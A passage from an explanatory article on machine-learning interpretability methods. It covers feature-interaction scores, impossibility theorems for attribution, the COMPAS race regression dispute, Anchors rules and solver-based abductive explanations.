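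Oh's formula turns the three changes into an interaction score of −0.2, and Oh reads negative scores as one feature moderating or suppressing another. But the score is also negative (−0.3) at (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), where each feature's effect depends on the other being present, because removing either one causes most of the change that removing both would. Reporting the three changes themselves is safer.

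### Interactions among many features

The same idea extends to larger groups. A three-way interaction is the amount by which a pair's interaction changes when a third value becomes known, which is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 in the example rule. In general, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, define it, the interaction of a group S in the presence of a set T is

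> ΔS v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S

Different indices average this quantity over T with different weights. The Shapley version gives equal total weight to each size of T, and the Banzhaf version gives equal weight to each T.

Calculating interactions exactly requires the value of all 2ⁿ sets of n features. Even listing the possible interactions takes a lot of computation, since 100 words have about 79 million interactions of up to five words. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that compute interactions could only handle about 20 features until recently.

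SPEX relies on most interactions being close to zero. It hides different combinations of words and records the model's output each time. It then represents the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. A term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of its group's words remain. SPEX chooses which words to hide so that the terms fall into a limited number of bins. If a bin contains only one large term, hiding further combinations of words flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies its words. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels.

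For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs. This number grows with the logarithm of the feature count, so 1,000 features need about 1.5 times as many runs. In tests on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% more accurately than single-feature scores did.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction. Another example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling"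 and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but testing it would require rewording the puzzle and running the model again.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. On two tasks, over 80% of the subgroups one word smaller than an important group were also important. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the full explanation's accuracy. ProxySPEX can fail if a group matters but its subgroups don't. For example, if the output depends on whether exactly one of two words is present (an exclusive-or), splitting on either word alone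 brings no improvement.

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also trains boosted trees but calculates the interactions much faster, and can then correct them using the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. The correction doesn't always help, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, because estimating large interactions from the errors adds a lot of noise. Many of the models in their tabular tests were boosted trees, which may favour this approach, but ProxySHAP also did best on other kinds of model.

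Other studies also suggest that a few interactions are often enough. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports that a typical input to a language model yields 50 to 150 interactions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's outputs on masked inputs. These results describe what happens when words are masked, so they don't guarantee good predictions when a user replaces one word with another.

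Kang and Butler both acknowledge that a list of 200 interactions is also hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets and hasn't been shown to help anyone improve a model's reasoning.

### Why scores can fail to predict a small change

People often use a feature's score to guess what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail completely, even for small changes. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

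- **The scores are complete and linear.** Complete scores, as before, add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. "Linear" here means that in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- **The model could be flexible.** The user knows only that it belongs to a class that includes functions with any behaviour of interest near the instance and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.
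- **Some baseline inputs are far enough away.** The feature takes continuous values, and some of the baseline values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Let p be the rule's chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and q its chance on the falling model where it does worst. By the theorem, p + q is at most 1. A coin toss reaches this limit with p = q = 0.5, and always answering "rising" reaches it with p = 1 and q = 0. The phrase "no better than random guessing" refers to this worst-case limit, and doesn't imply that every answer has a 50% chance of being wrong.

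The proof works by changing the model far from the instance. For example, suppose a model depends on one feature that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the instance has the value 0.5. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at 0.5 minus its average output.

1. Between 0.4 and 0.6, let model A return x and model B return 1 − x. One rises and the other falls, but both return 0.5 at the instance and average 0.5 over this range.
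2. Outside the range, choose outputs that average 0.125 for both models. The overall average is then 0.2, and the feature scores +0.3 in both.
3. Choose outputs that average 0.875 instead, and it scores −0.3 in both.

Any rule that uses only the score must treat A and B alike. If it outputs "rising" with probability p, it is correct for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. The same construction works for any score and any pair of behaviours near the instance.

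Such models could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although the networks for tabular data were small.

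Running the model on changed inputs avoids the problem, because it measures the behaviour in question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are needed if there is a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and a user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output as one feature moves by up to 0.05. Each randomly chosen value then has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five runs have a 92% chance of finding it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, the equivalent test takes about 20,000 runs.

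A rule's output can jump at a threshold, so there is no limit on how steeply it changes, and testing random values could miss a narrow interval between two thresholds. But if the thresholds are known, testing one value in each interval between them gives a complete answer for a single feature.

The theorem doesn't rule out every use of feature scores. It doesn't apply to linear models, or when the user knows enough about the model to exclude functions like A or B. It also doesn't cover gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove work for sufficiently small changes to the input of a smooth model. SHAP's score of +0.3 is still correct as a measure of how far the output is from its average in both models.

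### A disputed regression: COMPAS

Courts across the United States use COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its owner, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret, so outsiders have fitted their own models to its scores. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, describes the best-known attempt, which used records from Broward County, Florida.

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which is additive in the log-odds, to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The model predicted whether a defendant got a medium or high score instead of a low one, using race, age, gender, number of prior offences, charge severity and whether the person reoffended within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. ProPublica concluded that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with the other factors held equal. For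 the separate violent-crime score, the figure was 77%.

The 45% increase depends on the other features, because a model that is additive in the log-odds is not additive in probability. The figure is correct for a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no reoffence, whose probability rises from 18% to 26%. If he had five prior offences, the same coefficient would raise his probability from 45% to 57%, a relative increase of about 26%.

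Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that the regression has the wrong shape. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum that includes age. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, ought to lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted them and found a curve. Their estimates of how much the lowest score falls per year of age are:

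| General score | Fall per year | Violence score | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 0.056 | Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| 33 to 50 | 0.032 | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| Over 50 | 0.021 | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| | | Over 48 | 0.025 |

This matters for race because Black defendants in the data tend to be younger. If a regression underestimates how much youth raises the score, it can attribute part of that effect to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and used several machine-learning methods to predict the remainder. Adding race barely improved the predictions: with boosted trees, the typical error for the general score fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

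ProPublica's published tables show three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), not the linear age term that Rudin and colleagues describe. Bands can roughly follow a curve, so this part of their objection is wrong as stated. A weaker version still holds, because the model treats everyone within a band alike. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the violence score falls by about 0.9 between the ages of 18 and 24, which is within one band. If Black defendants are also younger within each band, some of the age effect could still end up in the coefficient for race.

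The evidence that race matters little is also weaker than it looks, because a small improvement in prediction can correspond to a meaningful difference between groups. If about half of the defendants are Black and race is unrelated to the other predictors, a fall in error from 0.520 to 0.506 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.24 points, as much as a four-year age difference makes for a young defendant. The gap could come from questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, which Rudin and colleagues didn't have. They acknowledge that only the company can verify their reconstruction.

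The dispute doesn't affect all of ProPublica's findings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This comparison uses no regression and doesn't assume additivity. Rudin and colleagues instead object that it doesn't take age and criminal history into account.

Neither analysis addresses the objection as directly as one that refits ProPublica's regression with a smooth curve for age and checks whether the coefficient for race shrinks would. Someone with access to COMPAS could settle the question about age by changing the age on a few questionnaires and recalculating the scores.

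## Finding a sufficient rule by sampling: Anchors

A list of feature scores doesn't indicate which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, came to see this as a serious flaw in linear explanations, including their own. *Anchors* (2018) gives the example of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive score, which is right for that sentence. But a reader who applies that score to a sentence containing "not good" will get the wrong answer.

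Their alternative is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is positive. A reader can see at once whether this rule applies to another sentence. If either word is missing, it gives no prediction.

### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is a rule A that the instance x satisfies and whose precision reaches a target τ, usually 95%:

> P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1) ≥ τ

Here f is the model, z is a randomly altered input drawn from a sampling distribution, and A(z) = 1 means that z meets all of the rule's conditions. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's conditions true and copy the rest of the row from real data.

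Many rules can reach the precision target, including one that lists every feature value of the instance, so Anchors selects the one with the greatest coverage.

### The search

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method builds rules up one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which covers every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that the instance meets, in every possible way. Drop any extension that covers no more than the best anchor found so far.
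3. Run the model on samples that satisfy each candidate, and keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision. (This is a beam search, and ten is the width of the beam.)
4. If any of the ten reaches the precision target, record the one with the greatest coverage.
5. Repeat until no candidates remain.

According to the *Anchors* documentation for Alibi, an open-source implementation, the software first bins continuous features at quantiles, as LIME does, so a rule's thresholds can only fall at bin edges.

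Step 3 uses most of the model runs. Testing every candidate equally often would waste runs on poor ones, so the method uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine, and each sample returns 1 if the model gives the explained prediction and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it samples from the current leader and from the other candidate with the highest upper bound. It stops once that upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. The procedure for finding the best ten is similar.

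A candidate that might be an anchor then gets more samples until the lower bound on its precision is above the target or the upper bound is below it. If every sample gives the explained prediction, this takes few samples. A rule with a precision of only 95% would produce 59 matches in a row less than 5% of the time, so 59 matches would be enough for a single test. KL-LUCB needs more because it compares many rules and checks the results repeatedly.

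Explanations can still be slow when the model is large. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 0.2 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on income data, but 513 seconds for the language model Llama 3 8B on film reviews. Their method stores half-finished rules from earlier explanations. For a similar new input, it replaces the features in a stored rule with the closest matches and continues the search from there. This cut the time for Llama to 59 seconds, while the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words and its coverage fell from 10% to 9%. The method was 2.9 to 4.6 times as fast on a second language model and 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast on the other models. Yu and colleagues report setting δ, the accepted risk that a rule misses its target, to 0.6, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. Unless 0.6 is a misprint, these times are for a much weaker guarantee than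 the original one.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. With the original settings, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% risk of accepting a rule whose precision is below the target because the samples happened to favor it. A rule that meets the target can still be wrong for up to 5% of the inputs it covers, and these exceptions may all lie in one region of the input space.

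The guarantee also covers only precision under the sampling distribution. The beam search can miss a rule with greater coverage, and the reported rule may include unnecessary conditions. The tolerance of 0.1 affects which candidates the search keeps in each round, but it doesn't lower the final precision target.

### The example rule

The example rule returns 1 if x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.6 and x3 ≥ 0.2. For the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), which gets a 0, some of the possible rules are:

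| Rule for output 0 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| x2 < 0.6 | 100% | 60% |
| x2 < 0.68 | 95.3% | 68% |
| Empty rule | 84% | 100% |

With a 95% precision target, Anchors prefers "x2 < 0.68" to "x2 < 0.6" because it covers more inputs, so the reported threshold can overshoot the true one. All of the exceptions have an x2 between 0.6 and 0.68, where the model outputs 1 for 40% of inputs. A reader who applies the rule at x2 = 0.65 therefore has a 40% chance of being wrong, not 5%. With a 99% target, the threshold could be no higher than about 0.615.

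In practice, the bins limit how far a threshold can drift. With edges at every tenth, "x2 ≤ 0.6" passes and "x2 ≤ 0.7" narrowly fails, so the reported threshold happens to be correct. With twenty bins, "x2 ≤ 0.65" passes and has greater coverage, so the reported threshold is too high. With quartiles, it is too low, because the widest precise rule on x2 is "x2 ≤ 0.5". Rules that barely pass are also hard to confirm by sampling. Confirming that the precision of "x2 < 0.68" is above 95% would take roughly 14,000 samples.

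At an 80% target the empty rule passes, because 84% of all inputs get a 0. This shows only that the output is common. Alibi's documentation interprets an empty rule as a sign that the prediction doesn't need any particular set of features, which would be a poor reading here because x1 and x2 each guarantee the output. The empty rule can also pass at a 95% target if the data are unbalanced. If only a tenth of inputs had x1 at 0.5 or below, 96.8% of all inputs would get a 0, and the method would return an empty rule for this instance.

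### Comparisons with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, tested an earlier version of the method that extended a single rule and aimed for the shortest one. They trained 400 boosted trees on each of two datasets, one on incomes and the other on whether and when hospital patients are readmitted. A simulated user saw one explanation, then applied an anchor to everyone who met its conditions or a LIME explanation to everyone within a chosen distance. Anchors gave more precise predictions than LIME at every level of coverage, and LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, which have more features. Two well-chosen anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data, although the models behaved simply over much of the input space, which favours short rules.

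The 2018 simulations gave LIME a better chance. One simulated user applied its linear function to every input. Another made a prediction only if the function gave a high enough probability, with a cutoff tuned on the test data to match the precision of anchors. The results for boosted trees were:

| Dataset | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME used everywhere | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned cutoff |
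|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Reoffending | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

No real user could tune the cutoff this way, so the first comparison is closer to ordinary use. But the last two columns suggest that LIME's scores contain more usable information than the 2016 results implied. On the income data, the tuned version covered about twice as much as anchors at the same precision, for all three kinds of model tested. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that a cutoff based on distance, as in 2016, did worse than one based on probability. Part of the earlier gap therefore came from a poor way of deciding where LIME applies, which is the very thing that LIME leaves to the reader. (Their user study, with 26 students, belongs with the other evidence on human readers.)

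The table also shows that a single anchor covers little of the data. Choosing ten anchors to overlap as little as possible raised coverage on the reoffending data to about 50%.

### A needed word that disappears

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, published the first theoretical analysis of the method, for models that classify text. By default, the software replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless token, with a probability of one half. The precision of a rule is therefore the chance that the prediction survives losing about half of the other words. (The 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but the released code didn't include that option.)

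Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor should contain both words, and usually it does. But if "very" appears five times, the chance that a sample loses all five copies is 1/32, or about 3%. The rule "contains 'good'" then has a precision of 97%, and "very" disappears from the explanation, although the model still requires it. With four copies the chance is about 6%, so "very" stays. Lopardo and colleagues proved this for a version that checks every possible set of words, and their experiments with the real software showed the same behavior.

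They also proved that the exhaustive version never includes a word that the model ignores. The real software sometimes does, because it estimates precision and searches only approximately. For linear models, the method tends to add words in order of their weight multiplied by a measure of their rarity.

### Signs of a misleading rule

A long rule with low coverage often means the instance is near a decision boundary. In an example from the 2018 paper, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

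Near a boundary, the extra conditions may be irrelevant to the instance's outcome. In the example rule, (0.4, 0.55, 0.4) gets a 0 only because its x2 is too low. If conditions can only use the quartiles, no rule on x2 alone reaches the 95% precision target, because "x2 ≤ 0.75" has a precision of 92%. The widest rule that passes is "x1 > 0.25 and x2 ≤ 0.75 and x3 ≤ 0.75", at 95.1%. Its conditions on x1 and x3 make an output of 1 rarer among the inputs it covers, but neither feature matters to this prediction. Finer bins would fix this. Sometimes the bins allow no rule that reaches the target, and Alibi then returns one that falls short, so the reported precision is always worth checking.

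Rare predictions also require long rules, even when the instance is far from any boundary. The instance (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) passes all three thresholds easily, but an exact rule for its output of 1 still requires all three conditions and covers at most 16% of inputs. A user can tell whether a long rule comes from a rare prediction or a nearby boundary by varying the instance's values slightly and checking whether the prediction changes.

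Anchors also shows the user only one rule, even when several are valid. With quartile bins, "x1 > 0.5" and "x2 ≤ 0.5" tie on precision and coverage for the first instance, so chance decides which one appears. This could mislead the loan applicant in the first section, who corrected x1 and was refused again because of x2. Lopardo and colleagues found evidence of such arbitrary choices when explaining a logistic regression on Yelp reviews. They measured how far each anchor overlapped with the words their theory predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.35 for all positive reviews, but 0.80 for those with a predicted probability below 75%. When the predicted probability is very high, many short rules pass the precision threshold, and the software picks among them at random. Running the search several times with different random seeds can reveal when the choice is arbitrary.

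An anchor's precision can also be lower on new data. In the 2018 simulations, anchors for a neural network on the reoffending data had a precision of 93.4% on the test set, slightly below the 95% target. The shortfall could be much larger if readers apply the rule to a different population from the one sampled. Anyone with suitable data can check the precision by selecting the cases that satisfy the rule and counting how many receive the same prediction as the explained case.

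### Rules from local trees and forests

Another way to get a rule is to fit a small decision tree around the instance and read off the path it follows. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which fits the tree to 1,000 artificial neighbours. To generate them, a genetic algorithm starts from copies of the instance, then repeatedly mixes and alters their feature values and keeps the best results. Half of the search selects close neighbours that get the same prediction as the instance, and the other half selects close neighbours that get a different one. The tree also provides rules for changing the outcome.

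LORE aims to generate equal numbers of neighbours with each outcome, so a common prediction doesn't lead to an empty rule as it can with Anchors. But LORE has no precision target, and its tree can disagree with the model even on the instance being explained. This happened in 5.8% of cases on reoffending data and 7.5% on credit data. A single tree fitted to the whole dataset disagreed more often, in 9.8% and 12% of cases. LORE's tree matched the model almost perfectly on the generated neighbours, but LORE had fitted it to those same neighbours.

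A tree can also leave out a condition that matters. In the example rule, all inputs with output 1 have x2 of at least 0.6. If the neighbours with output 0 all have a low x2, as the instance does, a single split on x2 separates the two groups. The tree would then wrongly imply that raising x2 alone is enough to change the output.

*ReasonX* (2026) also takes rules from a surrogate tree, and compares them with Anchors on 100 test instances. Its rules were longer, but had higher precision and coverage on average and were 10 to 100 times faster to compute. However, ReasonX can fail to return a rule if its tree isn't confident enough, while Anchors always returned one. ReasonX's averages may therefore leave out some of its hardest instances. This could also explain why its coverage rose as the required confidence increased, while Anchors' coverage fell.

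Rules extracted from a forest can instead serve as the model itself. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) grow a random forest that splits only at quantiles, such as deciles, so the same rules recur in many trees. They turn every node into a rule, keep the most frequent rules and average their outputs. On data about 887 Titanic passengers, this gave seven rules, of which five or six typically stayed the same when part of the data changed. The error, measured as the chance of ranking a random survivor below a random victim, was 0.17, compared with 0.13 for a full random forest. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to numerical outputs and reports accuracy similar to other rule-learning methods, with shorter and more stable lists.

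SIRUS produces a new model to use instead of the forest, so its rules don't explain the forest's individual predictions. No single SIRUS rule is sufficient for an output either. One Titanic rule gives women in first or second class a 95% chance of survival, but for a first-class woman who travelled without parents or children and paid more than £10.50, the seven rules average 64%. The ranking error depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure this gap.

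### How much a 95% rule rules out

Two anchors with different predictions can both apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this was possible but unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the original setup with three datasets and four kinds of model. They generated anchors for the whole validation set and used a logic solver to look for conflicting pairs. All 12 combinations of dataset and model had conflicts, with 0.25% to 9.38% of the pairs with different predictions conflicting.

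These percentages count pairs of rules, and the input that two rules share may never occur in reality. If it can occur, at least one of the rules is wrong there. In the example, the rule "x2 < 0.68" for output 0 conflicts with the exact rule for output 1 at (0.4, 0.65, 0.4). Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have fewer conflicts, but the loan data don't fit this. Logistic regression and a random forest had almost the same test accuracy on those data, but logistic regression had about eight times the rate of conflicts.

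Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model could otherwise have had on a random sample of inputs. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 100% is never informative, because a deep enough tree can produce any predictions on the sample in tiny leaves and still have exactly the stated precision overall. Anchors become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit, or if the precision is exactly 100%.

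"Uninformative" is a strong word for this result, because an input drawn at random from those that satisfy a 95% rule still has a 95% chance of getting the explained prediction, however deep the tree is. The theorem matters most to readers who need certainty about a particular case, such as an applicant who has been told that a rule decided the outcome. They need a precision of exactly 100%, which sampling can't establish. If 10,000 samples satisfy a rule and all get the explained prediction, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.03% of such inputs are exceptions.

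## Proving a sufficient rule from the model itself

Someone with access to the model itself, not just its outputs, can replace sampling with a proof. They write the model as a set of logical constraints, then use a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying constraints) to look for an input that obeys the rule but gets a different prediction. Any such input is an exception to the rule. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule's precision is 100% over the whole input space.

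The example rule needs only one constraint: the output is 1 if and only if x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.6 and x3 ≥ 0.2. To test whether x1 = 0.6 guarantees an output of 0, add the constraints "x1 = 0.6" and "the output is 1". No input can satisfy all three constraints, so the guarantee holds. If "x3 = 0.4" replaces "x1 = 0.6", the solver can return the input (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), which has an output of 1, so x3 = 0.4 alone does not guarantee an output of 0.

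According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), this works for a wide range of models if a mathematical description of the model is available. That excludes secret models such as COMPAS.

### Deleting features one at a time

A simple algorithm turns these checks into an abductive explanation:

1. Start with a list of all the instance's feature values.
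2. Take a feature from the list that hasn't been tested yet.
3. Ask the solver for an input that keeps all the other listed values but gets a different prediction.
4. If there is no such input, delete the feature from the list. Otherwise, keep it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had one test, then return the list.

For the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), which gets a 0, testing the features in numerical order goes like this:

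| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Can the output be 1? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 0.1, x3 = 0.4 | no | delete x1 |
| x2 | x3 = 0.4 | yes, at (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) | keep x2 |
| x3 | x2 = 0.1 | no | delete x3 |

The algorithm returns x2 alone, or x1 alone if it tests x2 before x1. It deletes x3 in every order because x3 is irrelevant to this prediction.

One pass through the features is enough because fixing more values can never break a guarantee. If the solver finds an exception after freeing x2, that exception still exists when other features are also free, so x2 doesn't need to be tested again. Features tested late are more likely to stay in the explanation, so the order of testing can be chosen to favor certain features.

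### The pit viper

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied this algorithm to boosted trees. Its running example is a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree, which tests one condition and returns a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper's score |
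|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

The encoding turns every path through a tree into an if-then constraint, such as "if the animal has a tail, the amphibian tree returns −0.0547". Further constraints add up the scores of each class's trees, although here each class has only one tree. The prediction "reptile" becomes six inequalities, each requiring the reptile score to exceed that of another class. To test a set of features, the solver searches for an animal that has those feature values but violates at least one inequality. The encoding of a realistic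 model has the same form, with a yes-or-no variable for each threshold on a numerical feature.

For the pit viper, this produces a rule with six conditions:

> if an animal has no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail, the prediction is "reptile"

The rule doesn't mention venom, the only feature the reptile tree tests, because a non-venomous snake's reptile score of −0.0445, though low, is still higher than its scores for the other six classes. The tail condition is necessary because without it, the solver can find a tailless, non-venomous animal that scores highest as an amphibian, at 0.0079.

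Anchors gave a shorter rule for the same snake: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model never uses two of the features in the rule, hair and teeth.

### Finding the other explanations

Replacing "has a tail" with "venomous" in the six-condition rule gives another abductive explanation. If the snake's venom is fixed, the reptile score stays at 0.0290 and exceeds the amphibian score even without a tail.

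The prediction has six contrastive explanations. Changing any one of feathers, milk, legs, fins or backbone is enough to alter the prediction, so each of these features is a contrastive explanation by itself. The sixth is the pair of tail and venom, which must both change to alter it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* showed that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In the example rule, the only contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}, and the abductive explanations {x1} and {x2} each contain one of its features.

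The deletion algorithm also works in the other direction. It starts with all the features free and tries fixing each one at the instance's value, keeping it fixed only if the prediction can still change. In the example rule, fixing x1 makes an output of 1 impossible, so x1 has to stay free, as does x2. Fixing x3 still allows an output of 1, so the remaining free features are {x1, x2}.

This duality can also be used to find the smallest abductive explanation. Each step tests the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far. The search ends if that set guarantees the prediction. Otherwise, the solver's exception leads to a new contrastive explanation, and the search continues. For the example rule, the search first tests the empty set, which fails and leads to the contrastive explanation {x1, x2}. It then tests {x1}, which guarantees the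 prediction.

### From exact values to ranges

A guarantee for the exact value x2 = 0.1 does not cover x2 = 0.11. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, widen each value to a range that still guarantees the prediction. They start from an abductive explanation and go through its features one at a time. For a numerical feature, they move each end of the range outwards in small steps and stop just before the solver finds an exception. For a categorical feature, they try adding the other values one by one. In the example rule, x2 = 0.1 becomes x2 < 0.6.

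One of their examples is a formula for student grades. The final score is the larger of the mark for an optional project and the weighted sum 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score from 7 up to but not including 9 is a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project gets a B. The quiz and project marks together guarantee it, because even perfect marks elsewhere would only raise the weighted sum to 8.5. The inflated version is "a quiz mark of up to 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8". The true upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9, so widening the ranges in steps stopped slightly short of both.

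The pit viper's "no legs" can be inflated too, because the model only checks whether an animal has six. The rule therefore also covers four-legged animals, and the model would classify a newt as a reptile. (The proof is about the model, which may itself be wrong.)

Widening one feature's range can limit how far another's can widen. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and the instance is (0.3, 0.3). Widening x1 first extends it to 0.7 and keeps x2 at 0.3, for a coverage of 21%. Stopping both at 0.5 would cover 25%. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) compares two methods on support vector machines and small neural networks. The first finds the furthest possible position of each bound in a single optimisation. The second initially limits how far some features can widen, to leave room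 for the rest. The second method covered up to 73% more inputs and took 56% more time.

### Redundant conditions in readable trees

Even a decision tree can need this kind of proof. A person can read off the path that an instance follows, but the path may contain conditions that made no difference to the output. Suppose a tree computes the example rule by checking x3, then x2, then x1. The instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) follows the path "x3 ≥ 0.2 and x2 < 0.6" to an output of 0. A reader could easily conclude that x3 counted against the instance, although x3 met its condition.

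*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a quick test for such conditions. A condition can be dropped from the path if every path to a different prediction still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions. Here the only path to an output of 1 requires x2 ≥ 0.6, which contradicts x2 < 0.6, so the condition on x3 can be dropped.

Reordering the tree's checks doesn't remove the redundancy, because an input that fails only the last check still follows a path with three conditions, even though the last one alone guarantees the output. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves more generally that if a function returns 1 when at least one of m yes-or-no features is 1, any tree that computes it has a path with m conditions where one would be enough.

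The same paper examined published trees built by algorithms designed to keep trees small and readable. Between 55% and 75% of their paths contained redundant features. One path had five conditions where two were enough. In trees learned from larger datasets, the redundant features sometimes outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

### What the proofs cost

The cost depends mainly on how hard it is to check one set of features.

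| Model | Checking one set of features | Finding a smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast | NP-hard |
| Random forest or boosted trees | needs a solver, can be slow | harder still |
| Neural network | needs a solver, often very slow | harder still |

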